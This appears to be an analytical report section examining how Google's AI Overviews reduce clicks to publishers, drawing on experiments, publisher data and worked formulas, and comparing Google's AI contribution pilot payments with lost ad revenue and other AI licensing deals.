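Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the selection problem by randomly choosing who would see Overviews. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a desktop Chrome extension. For two weeks in January and February 2026, 396 people used Google as normal. For another 374, the extension removed each Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

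The extension also recorded which searches would have produced an Overview, so the researchers could compare the two groups on those searches and use the rest as a check.

| Searches | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an Overview | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced an Overview | Searches with no outside click | 72% | 54% |
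| Google produced no Overview | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Google produced no Overview | Searches with no outside click | 50% | 47% |

AI Overviews cut unpaid clicks to outside sites by 38%, even counting clicks on links inside the Overview. On searches where Google produced no Overview for the extension to hide, the differences between the groups were small and not statistically significant. PPC Land reported that a June 2026 revision put the loss at 39.8%.

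The table also helps to judge the simpler studies. Comparing 0.38 clicks with 0.63 in the first group's data alone would suggest that Overviews cut clicks by 40%, very close to the experimental result. For the share of searches with any outside click, the simple comparison gives a fall of 44% and the experiment 39%. Among these users, selection accounted for little of the gap, though in principle it could have produced all of it.

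Counting only clicks on the first result explains much of the remaining difference from Advanced Web Ranking's 52%. More than 80% of the Overviews appeared at the top of the page. On those searches, Agarwal and Sen found that clicks on the first result fell from 0.23 per search to 0.12, a 48% drop. Lower results lost fewer clicks. When the Overview appeared further down the page, total clicks hardly changed, but Google may place Overviews there for different kinds of searches.

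The experiment's main limitation is its sample of active desktop users in one country. People may behave differently on phones, where an Overview can fill the screen. Google also changed the product after the data collection ended, with five updates in May that added more links and more context around them (The Next Web, 2026). Advanced Web Ranking's figures from July, after those updates, still show the first result's rate at about half.

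Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode for all their searches. Those who stayed in the study clicked through to publishers much less than people using ordinary Google. But many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so those who remained may have been unusually content with AI answers. The result suggests that AI Mode reduces clicks more than Overviews do, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the reduction.

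### From one search to all search traffic

Overviews appeared on about 42% of the searches in the experiment, so a 38% loss of clicks on those searches does not mean that a site loses 38% of its Google traffic. If the other 58% of searches keep producing 0.63 clicks each, the average across all searches falls from 0.622 clicks to 0.525, or by about 16%.

That total depends heavily on how common Overviews are. Xu and colleagues found them on only 13.7% of trending searches, which often concern breaking news or sport. In DataForSEO's panel of 20 million search terms, which RevScope cites, the share with Overviews rose from 5.93% in September 2024 to 61.43% in August 2026. At 61%, the same calculation gives a loss of about 23%. The loss could be larger for a site that mostly answers questions and much smaller for one that people search for by name.

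*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measures the effect of Overviews on Wikipedia's total search traffic. Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not reach the European Union until 2025. The paper compares monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, before and after the American launch. English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German. A similar comparison with French, covering about 531,000 articles, showed a 4.82% fall. Together the estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia a month.

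Those percentages include readers who could not have seen an Overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the entire decline came from American readers, their search visits dropped by roughly 13%. That is fairly close to the 16% from the experiment. The match may be a coincidence, because Overviews were much rarer in 2024 and Google introduced them in other countries during the year.

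The result is sensitive to the assumption that English traffic would otherwise have followed the same trend as German and French traffic. The estimate remains clearly negative only if other causes pushed the English and German trends apart by no more than 40% of their largest divergence before the launch. For French, the limit is 35%. A shorter comparison with Japanese gave a fall of 16.53%, which supports the direction of the effect, but its size depends heavily on the comparison language. Xu and colleagues cite this research for a fall of about 15%, but the October 2026 version reports a fall of near 5%.

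AI Overviews don't necessarily hurt every site. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, compared communities on the discussion site Reddit that Google's content rules treat differently, and found that Overviews increased comments by 12%. However, comments don't measure visits, and Reddit is unusual. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that Overviews cite Reddit very often, although it seldom ranks near the top of ordinary results, so it had less to lose and more to gain from the new links.

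| Study | What fell | Size of fall | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Web Ranking, July 2026 | First result's click-through rate when an Overview appears | 52% | Different searches in each group |
| Chapekis and colleagues, March 2025 | Visits to search pages that led to a click on a result | 47% | Overviews checked weeks later |
| Agarwal and Sen, early 2026 | All unpaid outside clicks when an Overview appears | 38% | US desktop users only |
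| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2024 | All search visits to English Wikipedia | About 5% | Depends on matching language trends |

### Publishers' own figures

Publishers' analytics show how many visits they lost, but not why. Press Gazette's *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* reports data from eight leading publishers, gathered by the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body. The publishers' visits from Google Search fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. The AOP projected that, at this rate, page views from Google would halve by the third quarter of 2027.

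The date is correct only if the count starts in early 2025. The share of traffic left after *n* quarters is 0.929ⁿ, which reaches one half after about 9.4 quarters. Nine quarters after the first quarter of 2025, 51.5% is left, and after ten, 47.9%. On the AOP's trend, the publishers had already lost 31% by the second quarter of 2026 and would lose another 31% of what remained by the third quarter of 2027. But AOP's *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026, and a reader then could easily have thought that half of the current traffic would be gone within about a year.

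The larger problem is that the AOP projected more than two years ahead from a single quarterly change. Interest in news, travel and shopping varies with the season, which may explain part of a fall from winter to spring. Four more quarters had ended by the time the AOP published its projection, and traffic in those quarters would test the trend much better.

A survey by Digital Content Next, an American trade association, avoids the seasonal problem by comparing the same weeks in two years. Tobitt (2025), in *UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic*, reported that visits from Google Search to the 19 companies surveyed fell by a median of 10% in May and June 2025. The median fall was 7% for news companies and 14% for the others. According to Xu and colleagues, twice as many publishers reported declines as gains.

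Chartbeat, a web analytics company, has a much larger sample of more than 2,500 news sites. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* cites Chartbeat data showing that traffic to these sites from Google Search fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025. The American presidential election probably raised traffic in the starting month. Traffic from Google Discover also fell, by 21%. Overviews in Search cannot directly explain that decline, because readers don't type questions into Discover.

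The sites most like the pilot's members may have lost the largest share of their visits from Google. Playwire's *Google's AI Overviews Update* (2026) cites a Chartbeat study in which these visits fell over two years by 60% for small publishers and 47% for medium ones. Playwire is an advertising technology company that serves publishers, and its summary does not separate the effect of Overviews from other causes of the decline.

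MailOnline, the website of the *Daily Mail*, offers more direct evidence because it compared searches on which it ranked first. Carly Steven, who ran its search strategy, told an industry congress in 2025 that its click-through rate in that position was about 13% on desktop and 20% on mobile. With an Overview on the page, the rates dropped to less than 5% on desktop and 7% on mobile, as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Shocking 56% CTR drop*. A lower ranking can't explain the drop, but the searches themselves may have differed, as in Advanced Web Ranking's comparison.

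### Other reasons for falling traffic

Some of the best-known losses began before Overviews existed. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Google launched Overviews for all American users in May 2024, 25 months into that 36-month period. Overviews may have contributed to the later part of the fall, but the total doesn't measure their effect.

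The Wall Street Journal reported the same figure for Business Insider, and a fall of just over half at HuffPost in three years and nearly as much at the *Washington Post*, in a passage reproduced by Claremont McKenna College. These numbers are estimates from the data company Similarweb, not the publishers' own counts. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) shows in simulations that a before-and-after comparison can exaggerate a real fall when an outside company bases its estimates partly on older traffic or other sources of visits. In one simulation, reported traffic rose while true traffic declined.

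A publisher can separate some of the causes of a drop in clicks itself, because clicks equal impressions multiplied by click-through rate. Suppose a site's pages appear in 100,000 searches a month with a click-through rate of 10%, which brings 10,000 visits. A year later, fewer people search for its subjects and impressions drop to 80,000. Google also ranks the site lower, which would reduce the rate to 8%, and Overviews reduce it further to 6%. The site now gets 4,800 visits, 52% fewer than before. Without Overviews it would have had 6,400, so they removed a quarter of the visits it would otherwise have had, and the other two changes caused the rest of the decline. To find the 8%, the publisher would need to compare similar searches with and without Overviews at the same ranking position.

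Chatbots reduce traffic in a way that Search Console can't measure. When someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of searching Google, the recipe site loses an impression as well as a possible visit, so its owner sees what looks like falling demand.

Ranking changes and chatbots also complicate individual cases such as The Planet D, a travel blog. Xu and colleagues write that it shut down after its traffic fell by 90% following the introduction of Overviews. The timing makes Overviews a plausible cause, but the experiment found a far smaller loss even for searches that all produced an Overview, so something else probably contributed too. Richard Reeves, the AOP's managing director, similarly told The Media Leader that AI was "not the only cause" of his members' falling revenue in early 2026.

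Overviews don't account for all searches that end without clicks. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis in which as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to a public website. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, half of the searches with no Overview ended without an outside click.

### Google's answer on click volume and quality

In July 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI Overviews were driving "over 10% more queries globally" for the kinds of searches that show them, as quoted in *Google’s AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025). If each search produces 38% fewer clicks to outside sites, people would have to search about 60% more to keep total clicks the same. With 10% more searches, those sites would still get almost a third fewer clicks.

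Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how often people searched with and without Overviews. Two weeks may be too short to reveal a change in habits, so their result does not disprove Pichai's figure, but it makes it unlikely that extra searches are replacing the lost clicks.

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, has claimed that pages get more clicks when they are linked in Overviews than they would as ordinary listings. The Media Leader noted that Google had not published evidence for this. The claim could be true for pages that normally rank so low that almost any citation would bring them more clicks. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results.

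In Seer's data, the click-through rate was about 2.1% for pages cited in an Overview, 0.9% for other pages on the same results page, and 3.3% when there was no Overview. Citation therefore seems to soften the loss for cited pages, but it would redistribute clicks without replacing the ones that disappear. Cited pages may also be the ones readers would have preferred anyway. In a later article about their experiment, Agarwal and Sen wrote that links inside Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks.

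Google has also said that the remaining clicks are higher quality, meaning visitors are more interested in what they find. Jason Kint, who heads Digital Content Next, dismissed the claim as vague when Digiday asked about his association's survey. Agarwal and Sen tested it by measuring how long people stayed on outside sites and how often they left quickly, and found no difference between the groups. A publisher might still gain if those visitors were more likely to subscribe or buy something, which the experiment did not measure.

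Until recently, publishers could do little to check these claims on their own sites, because Search Console did not report clicks from AI features separately. Google added this data on 1 December 2026, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*. Google said half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI search features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall.

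Early checks gave mixed results. *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) reports that Google's claim did not hold for most of the websites examined, but cautions that they were not a fair sample. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) describes a check of ten sites whose combined click-through rate in AI features was less than half their rate in web search. Other site owners found equal or better rates in AI features, according to *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026). These findings don't necessarily contradict Google, since its claim counts every site equally and could be true even if half of the sites did much worse.

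A high click-through rate in AI features would not show that a site had gained visitors. Suppose a page gets 200 clicks from 1,000 searches. Google then adds an Overview to all of these searches, and clicks on the page's ordinary listing fall to 100. The Overview cites the page in 100 of the searches, and 12 people follow the link. The page's click-through rate is 12% in the AI feature and about 11% overall, but its total clicks have fallen from 200 to 112.

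Opting out also doesn't show how many clicks a site loses to AI Overviews. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, described a site that withdrew from the AI features to estimate how many of its visits came from them. Losing that 21% is one reason a publisher might not opt out. But when one site leaves, Google can still answer the same questions from other sites' pages, and the Overview remains above the site's ordinary listing. To find out how many visits the site would get without Overviews, Google would have to hide them from a random group of searchers, as Agarwal and Sen did, and publish the results.

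## How the payments compare with lost advertising revenue and other AI deals

No member of the pilot has published its payments alongside an estimate of the visits that AI Overviews cost it, so comparing the two takes a calculation with assumed inputs. The share of advertising revenue that a site loses to Overviews, L, is roughly

L = g × a × d,

where g is the share of ad revenue that came from Google Search visits before Overviews, a is the share of those visits that came from searches that now show an Overview, and d is the fall in clicks on those searches.

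If a site earned $10,000 a month from ads, half of it from Google visits, g is 0.5. For the other inputs, Keys reported July 2026 figures of Overviews on 43% of desktop results pages and 52% fewer clicks on the first result. The site would then lose 0.5 × 0.43 × 0.52 = 11.18% of its ad revenue, or $1,118 a month, leaving $8,882.

The Information reported that several small and midsize sites in the pilot received payments worth less than 0.1% of their ad revenue. At that rate, Google would pay this site less than $8.88 a month, or less than 0.8% of what it lost. A payment equal to a share p of the remaining ad revenue covers p × (1 − L) / L of the loss, where L is the share of ad revenue lost, so the percentage doesn't depend on the site's size. To cover the whole loss, Google would have to pay 12.6% of the remaining ad revenue, about 126 times the reported 0.1% limit.

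The larger payments could come much closer to covering the loss. At the same loss rate, $1 million a year covers it if the publisher's ad revenue was below about $8.9 million a year. If ad revenue was $50 million, the loss is $5.6 million and the payment covers 18% of it. The publisher that joined later and averaged perhaps $10,000 to $20,000 a month would break even with ad revenue of about $89,000 to $179,000 a month, and the payment would then be more than a tenth of that revenue. Since the publisher said the money was a small part of its business, the payment probably doesn't cover its loss.

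### How much the inputs matter

Each row after the first changes one input for the site that earned $10,000 a month.

| Case | g | a | d | Monthly loss | Payment at 0.1% | Share of loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.52 | $1,118 | $8.88 | 0.8% |
| Smaller fall in clicks | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.38 | $817 | $9.18 | 1.1% |
| Less dependence on Google | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.52 | $671 | $9.33 | 1.4% |
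| More searches with Overviews | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | $1,586 | $8.41 | 0.5% |
| Very small fall in clicks | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.10 | $215 | $9.79 | 4.6% |

The payment stays below 5% of the loss in every row. A payment of 0.1% would cover the whole loss only if clicks on searches with Overviews fell by less than half of one per cent, with g and a as in the first row. Large errors in the inputs would therefore not change the finding for the lowest-paid sites, but they would change the finding for the early participant. If clicks fall by 10% instead of 52%, $1 million a year covers the loss of a publisher with up to $46.5 million in ad revenue.

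The 43% is the weakest input because it is a share of results pages, and the formula requires a share of clicks. The two shares were close in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, where Google produced an Overview for 42% of searches, and those searches accounted for about 40% of outside clicks when the extension hid the Overviews. But a single site can be far from the average. A site that converts cups to grams may get nearly all its Google visits from searches with Overviews, while a local newspaper may get very few that way if most of its readers search for it by name.

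A publisher that measured this share today would also get too low a number, because Overviews have already removed some of the visits it needs to count. If 43% of a site's Google visits once came from these searches and 52% of those visits disappeared, the searches would now account for only 27% of its Google visits.

The assumed 50% share of revenue from Google is high for some large publishers. Fortune (2025) reported that Google searches still brought People Inc., the American publisher of *People* and *InStyle*, between 25% and 30% of its visits. The third row uses 30%, though the company's share of visits from Google was presumably higher before Overviews. A small site with no newsletter or social media following could depend on Google for far more than half of its revenue.

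The second row replaces the 52% fall in clicks with the 38% from Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which covers all outside results, not just the first. A 10% drop might be a reasonable assumption for a site whose readers want something a summary can't replace, such as a printable sewing pattern.

### Ad rates, AI Mode and the Gemini app

The formula includes only visits lost to Overviews, but the pilot also pays for contributions to AI Mode and the Gemini app. Part of the $8.88 could be for answers in those products, which probably also reduced visits to the site. Including those lost visits would lower the share of lost advertising revenue that the payment covers.

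Treating every visit as equally valuable is a more serious simplification. Visits to People Inc.'s main sites fell by 22% in a year, while its revenue from programmatic advertising, which software sells automatically, grew (Cross-Kovoor, 2026, *Open Marketplace Programmatic Revenues Grow*). If all of that revenue came from those visits, the average visit brought in at least 28% more than before. Digiday reported that Quinn, speaking for the company, told investors that ad rates were up "significantly" and credited the quality of the content and the sales team's work.

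People Inc.'s ad revenue grew, but it might have grown more with its old traffic, because each missing visit is worth more when advertisers pay more per visit. The formula would overstate the loss if the lost readers were the least valuable ones, such as people who read one line and left. Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this in the time people spent on outside sites, but they didn't measure ad revenue.

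People Inc. also has more revenue that does not depend on visits to its sites than most members of the pilot. In the second quarter of 2026, this revenue was $125 million, or 43% of its digital revenue, from sources including events, sponsorship, email and licensing. A blog funded only by display ads has no such revenue, and probably no sales team to negotiate higher rates.

### Whether lost traffic is the right measure

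Google does not present the pilot as compensation for lost visits. It told Davies and Guaglione that the reward comes on top of the traffic and tools it already provides, and Erickson did not mention lost traffic. Critics still judge the payments as compensation, and by that measure the smallest are close to nothing.

Lost advertising revenue and contribution to AI answers can rank the same sites in opposite order. A cookery site might lose $1,000 a month because AI Overviews now give the usual oven temperature for choux pastry, which the model can supply without the site's page. Another site's unusual tip about egg whites might shape thousands of answers in the Gemini app without losing the site any visits, because the people who get those answers would never have searched for the tip. Payments for lost revenue would therefore all go to the first site, while payments for contribution would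 all go to the second.

Opting out separates the measures further, because a site that withdraws from AI Overviews can still lose clicks to them although it contributes nothing.

The best argument for counting lost traffic is that visits used to fund recipe testing and news reporting, and $8.88 a month will not fund new work. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) adds that AI products need a continuous supply of good human writing, so an AI company that destroys publishers' income eventually damages its own product. Some publishers already treat AI deals as a substitute for visits. Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings* quotes Reed of USA Today Co. as saying the company had focused on licensing "because we don't see the traffic coming back".

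Compensating publishers for every lost click would tie payments to the old distribution of traffic, though. A site that had ranked first for a fact available on a hundred other pages would collect the most money, while a new site with better information would get nothing because it had no traffic to lose. Google also never promised publishers a fixed number of visits, and changes to its ranking have always moved traffic from some sites to others.

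Brookings has a different objection to the traffic measure, which is that it leaves out most of what publishers supply. The commentary lists training material, language and reasoning ability, factual grounding, current information and civic legitimacy among their contributions. A model can summarise a fetched page only because it first learned to write from a huge number of other pages. On this view, paying only for grounding leaves publishers unpaid for the training material.

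Google rejects the claim about training. Roxanne Carter, its head of public policy for copyright, told British lawmakers that training on open web pages is statistical analysis and needs no licence, according to Digiday's *The Rundown*. Google also distinguished answers that name or link to a source, which may involve copyright and payment, from answers that do neither. The pilot doesn't follow this distinction, since a page can earn money from an answer that never names it.

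Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, cites AirOps research that found only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its final answers. He argues that the rest still has value, because sources that don't appear in an answer can shape it, and a page that doesn't help with one question may be essential for another. That reasoning supports a standing fee for access to a site as well as a fee for use, but the pilot pays nothing for access.

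Google's *Our experiment on the value of European news content* reports that removing this news left Search ad revenue unchanged and reduced usage by 0.8%. By that measure the price of news would be near zero, but the result has little bearing on the pilot, which extends well beyond news. For example, advertisers pay a lot to reach people searching for washing machine reviews. Accurate news can also make people trust Google's answers without increasing ad revenue that day.

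Lost traffic is a good way to judge whether the pilot can keep a site in business, but a poor way to judge whether Google pays a fair price for a contribution.

### What other AI companies pay

Deals with other buyers give some idea of what AI companies will pay when they negotiate, or when they state a formula in advance.

| Buyer | Payment | What it buys | Share of publisher's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
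| OpenAI, from News Corp | Reportedly over $250 million in five years, partly in credits | Current and archived news, for training and answers | About 0.5% a year |
| Amazon, from the New York Times | Reportedly $20–25 million a year | News, recipes and sports coverage, for training and Alexa | Nearly 1% |
| Microsoft's marketplace | Per use; no public total | Use of publishers' content in AI products | Unknown |
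| ProRata | Half of the ad revenue from its answers | Use of publishers' content in those answers | Unknown |

OpenAI and News Corp did not give a value for their May 2024 deal, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *OpenAI to start using news content from News Corp*. The Wall Street Journal reported the $250 million figure, and News Corp owns the paper, so it was well placed to know. The total includes credits for using OpenAI's technology, so the cash portion is less than $250 million (The Japan Times, 2024).

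The deal comes to $50 million a year if spread evenly. News Corp's revenue for the year to June 2024 was about $10 billion, which gives the 0.5% in the table. That revenue includes book publishing and property listings, but the deal covers only News Corp's major news and information publications, according to OpenAI's announcement, which VentureBeat quoted. The payment is therefore a larger share of the revenue from those publications.

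In May 2025, the New York Times announced an agreement with Amazon covering its journalism, its cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reported that it was the newspaper's first AI deal. The Wall Street Journal later reported the price, citing unnamed sources, in an article that To Vima republished. TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon* reported that the deal lets Amazon train its models on the material and offer summaries through its voice assistant, Alexa.

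The Times's "nearly 1%" is a share of total revenue, while the pilot's 0.1% is a share of ad revenue. If advertising supplied a fifth of the newspaper's revenue, Amazon's $25 million would equal almost 5% of its ad revenue, nearly fifty times the upper limit for the small and midsize sites. That would cover close to 45% of an 11% loss of ad revenue, although Amazon did not cause that loss and does not claim to make up for it.

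Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace resembles the pilot more closely because it ties payment to use. In Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*, Neil Vogel, chief executive of People Inc., called it "a la carte", in contrast to OpenAI's "all you can eat" lump sum. MediaPost's *IAC Reports Slight Q3 Revenue Decline, People Inc. Joins Microsoft's Publisher Marketplace* describes a market where publishers offer content and AI companies pay to use it.

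Publishers have more say over price there than in Google's pilot, where Google is the only buyer and sets the price. They set a minimum, and a buyer can accept it or go elsewhere, according to Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?*. Nikhil Kolar, a vice president at Microsoft AI, said pricing was still "extremely complex", because buyers couldn't predict their bills if every article and every use had a separate price.

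ProRata's terms are the easiest to understand. The company makes an AI search box that publishers place on their own sites, and sells ads beside the answers. Its chief business officer, Annelies Jansen, told the Reuters Institute that ProRata gives half of the resulting revenue to the publishers whose content the answer used, in proportion to how much each supplied. A publisher gets its share even when the reader asks the question on a competitor's site.

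A publisher can receive a generous percentage of revenue and still earn very little. If ads beside 1,000 answers bring in $20 and publishers share half of it, a site that supplied a fifth of the material gets $2. To replace the $1,118 in the starting estimate, the site would have to supply a fifth of the material for 559,000 answers every month. Digiday asked eight publishers to rate AI companies' deals in 2025, and reported that some considered ProRata's terms fair but that payouts had been minimal at best. Google's products have a far larger audience than ProRata's, so a much smaller percentage could bring a publisher more money.

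### Why large publishers are a poor match for small sites

The New York Times and News Corp sold much more than Google buys through the pilot. Their deals include the right to train models, and News Corp's also includes its archives. Even if every publisher got the same price per influenced answer, these two would also be paid for the other things they sold.

AI companies may also be paying partly to avoid lawsuits. The Times was already suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright when it signed with Amazon, which gave Amazon a reason to prefer a contract to a dispute. Brookings observes that AI companies typically reach individual agreements with well-known publishers, which are also the most able to sue. Small publishers can rarely afford to take a technology company to court.

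Negotiating individual deals costs too much at a small scale. The site in the starting estimate once earned $120,000 a year from ads. A fee worth 1% of that would bring in $1,200 a year, which a few hours of a lawyer's time could use up. People Inc. had digital revenue of $269 million in the third quarter of 2025, so even a fee of 0.1% would bring in $269,000 a quarter. Negotiating with small sites is also expensive for the buyer, which would need thousands of contracts to match the content it gets from one large publisher. Google's standard terms in Search Console avoid most of that expense, but they give small sites no opportunity to bargain.

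Published deals also show only what publishers that reached an agreement got. Madhav Chinnappa, who spent more than a decade at Google and now advises the publisher Mediahuis, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appeared to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Microsoft's marketplace had eight publishers at the end of 2025, and executives at several other companies told Digiday that Microsoft had not answered them. Brookings describes local newspapers and specialised outlets as effectively absent from the licensing market. For most small sites, the realistic alternative to the pilot is no payment rather than 1% of revenue.

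Even that comparison is becoming less useful, because large deals seem to be getting rarer. Pachal reported in October 2026 that a publishing executive at a London event had said talks with AI companies had almost stopped. Buyers are moving towards paying by use instead. In July, for instance, Cloudflare switched from charging AI companies each time they crawl a page to paying publishers when their content contributes to an answer.

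Such schemes would be a fairer comparison for Google's rates, since small sites can join some of them. The RSL Collective, a non-profit group with about 1,500 media members, wants to sell AI companies a single licence to all its members' content, so that members share the cost of negotiation. Its licensing plan was not yet active when the Reuters Institute wrote about it. Until these schemes produce payout figures for typical small members, the pilot's 0.1% has no close equivalent.

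Exa, a company that crawls the web and sells AI developers access to what it collects, has a public price of $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages, according to Pachal. The recipe site in the earlier example made ten times as much, $10, from ads for every 1,000 pages that people opened. Exa's price is also not a payment to publishers. Jonathan Roberts, chief innovation officer at People Inc., complained that companies of this kind take content for free and resell it. Even if Exa passed on every cent, a site would have to supply more than 1.1 million pages a month to earn back $1,118.

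## What publishers, critics and Google said about the scheme

Most published reactions to the AI contribution pilot come from unnamed people, and it is often unclear whether they are part of the pilot. The named critics quoted below were talking about other Google schemes or policies, and most commented before anyone outside the pilot knew what it paid.

| Reaction to the pilot | Who said it | In the pilot? |
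|---|---|---|
| Early payments are "peanuts" | A publishing executive, to Digiday (Digital Matters) | Unclear |
| "It's quite black box" | A person quoted by Davies and Guaglione | Unclear |
| Google decides for itself what content is worth | An executive at a participating publisher, to The Information | Yes |
| The scheme looks like a "legal fig leaf" | Critics, according to Davies and Guaglione | Unclear |
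| It is a chance to learn what content Google's AI values | Publishers, according to The Information | Apparently |
| It is an early-stage pilot for learning how to reward good content | Google | Runs it |

### Complaints that the payments are too small

"Peanuts" is a fair description of the payouts reported for several small and midsize sites, which were less than 0.1% of ad revenue, but not of the more than $1 million a year that the early participant receives. Schwartz quoted The Information's judgement that the programme was "unlikely to silence" publishers' complaints.

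In a June 2026 policy paper, Google argued that AI companies should be free to use the open web, but accepted that publishers should be able to opt out. It also said it was exploring new forms of "value exchange" with them. Before the payouts became known, Press Gazette said in its newsletter *Anger over pay-per-click journalist contracts* that it hoped this meant "actual money rather than magic beans". The pilot does pay publishers, but $5 a month may make little difference to a blog.

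Google told Davies and Guaglione that the early-stage pilot was meant to show it how to reward good content, and that any payment comes on top of the visits and tools publishers already get from Google. If the rates are experimental, a low payment today may not be Google's final offer, which is a fair point about a test less than a year old. But Google has set no public end date and has not said what result would lead it to pay more. Google's second point is harder to accept, because its AI answers have been reducing the traffic it counts as part of the reward.

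A better defence of the small payments is that sites outside the pilot get nothing for the same use of their pages. Joining takes little work, and members can leave whenever they like. If signing up takes an hour that the owner values at $40, a payment of $5 a month makes up for it in eight months. But Google has not published the full terms, so outsiders can't tell whether members give up any legal claims against the company.

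This may be why Davies and Guaglione found that the pilot appealed more to small and midsize publishers than to large ones. A hobby site has no licensing deal to protect, while a large publisher asking an AI company for millions of dollars a year would not want the company to point out that the publisher already accepts $200 a month from Google for the same articles. This finding is evidence of which publishers will take the money, but not of whether they are satisfied with it.

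### The "black box" and the hope of learning from it

The "black box" complaint is accurate, since members see one monthly sum but not how it is calculated. Google could reply that publishing the formula would invite abuse. If publishers knew that unusual facts earned more than common ones, some would fill their pages with claims that no other site makes, true or not. Search engines keep much of their ranking method secret for a similar reason.

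But Google could disclose the results and still keep its method secret. Search Console already reports searches and clicks without revealing how Google ranks pages. A list of the pages that earned money, with the number of paid contributions for each, would reveal more about the method than the current total does, but much less than publishing the formula would.

The lack of detail also undermines the most favourable view publishers have expressed. According to the passage Schwartz quoted, some see the pilot as a chance to learn what content is valuable to Google's AI and adapt their own to match. That is hard to learn from a monthly total that changes for unknown reasons.

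As a hypothetical example, a site's payments average $100 a month, with a standard deviation of $50. The owner starts publishing detailed repair guides and compares the average payment for *n* months before the change with the average for *n* months after it. If the months are independent, the standard error of the difference is

50 × √(2/n) dollars.

A rise needs to be about twice the standard error before the owner can be reasonably confident that it isn't chance. If the guides raise earnings by 50%, that takes eight months of data from before the change and eight from after. If they raise earnings by 10%, it takes 200 months of each, or nearly 17 years, and Google will presumably have changed its models and rates many times by then.

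A company with forty similar sites could learn whether repair guides raise its earnings much faster than a single blog could, provided Google reports each site's earnings separately. It could add guides to twenty sites, leave the other twenty alone and compare the two groups over the same months. Ten months would supply the 200 monthly figures per group needed to detect a 10% rise, and a change in Google's rates would not distort the comparison because it would affect both groups. Large networks of sites therefore have more to gain from such a test than a single blog does, although the pilot attracts smaller publishers.

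Google calls the pilot a way to learn, which is probably true, but publishers get very little of what Google learns. Google can see which pages influenced which answers for every member, and it can vary the rates and watch how publishers respond.

### Google as the only judge of the price

An executive at a company in the pilot told The Information that Google seemed to be testing an arrangement in which it takes publishers' material and alone decides its value. This complaint deserves more weight than most because it comes from a participant, and what is known of the rules supports it. It is unclear how much a publisher would gain from having a say in the price.

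Buttle (2025) argued in *Google's AI deals repeat Showcase playbook*, a comment piece for Press Gazette, that Google would gain a great deal from the News AI pilot, its separate programme of negotiated deals with news organisations. He compared those deals with News Showcase, which he called a hidden product with no meaningful use to readers. He wrote that the real purpose of both was to secure Google's access to content and to head off legal and regulatory challenges. He wanted a genuine marketplace instead, and the table compares his conditions for one with the contribution pilot.

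| Buttle's marketplace | AI contribution pilot |
|---|---|
| All journalism businesses can take part | Google selects the members, in news and other fields |
| Google pays by usage in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini | Google pays in all three, but only for contributions it judges significant |
| Publishers set their prices | Google sets the price |
| Publishers choose when to license their content | Members can leave, but need separate settings to stop the use |

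The pilot is closer to this marketplace than the deals Buttle was criticising were. He expected Google to sign the largest publishers first, leaving smaller ones "in the cold", and to pay flat fees unrelated to use. In the pilot, Google has done roughly the opposite on both, but it still controls the price.

A right to set prices would help some publishers much more than others. If a site charged five cents per contribution and Google could find the same fact on another page for one cent, Google would use the other page. The site would gain only from information that Google could not easily replace. A recipe site that mostly repeats standard oven temperatures might earn less by setting its own price than by accepting Google's.

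Jason Kint of Digital Content Next, also speaking about Google's deals with news companies, told Press Gazette that publishers had built their Showcase income into their annual plans. Refusing Google's new terms would therefore probably mean newsroom layoffs, he said, while suing could cost hundreds of millions. "Very few are going to want to do anything except sign," he said.

A blog that earns $5 a month from the contribution pilot won't come to depend on it, but the early participant might. If it hires staff based on an income of $1 million a year, it will find it hard to leave if the payments fall. Google can pay less without renegotiating a contract because it values the contributions again each month. The News AI deals, by contrast, run for two years, according to Press Gazette.

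### The opt-out control and the power to bargain

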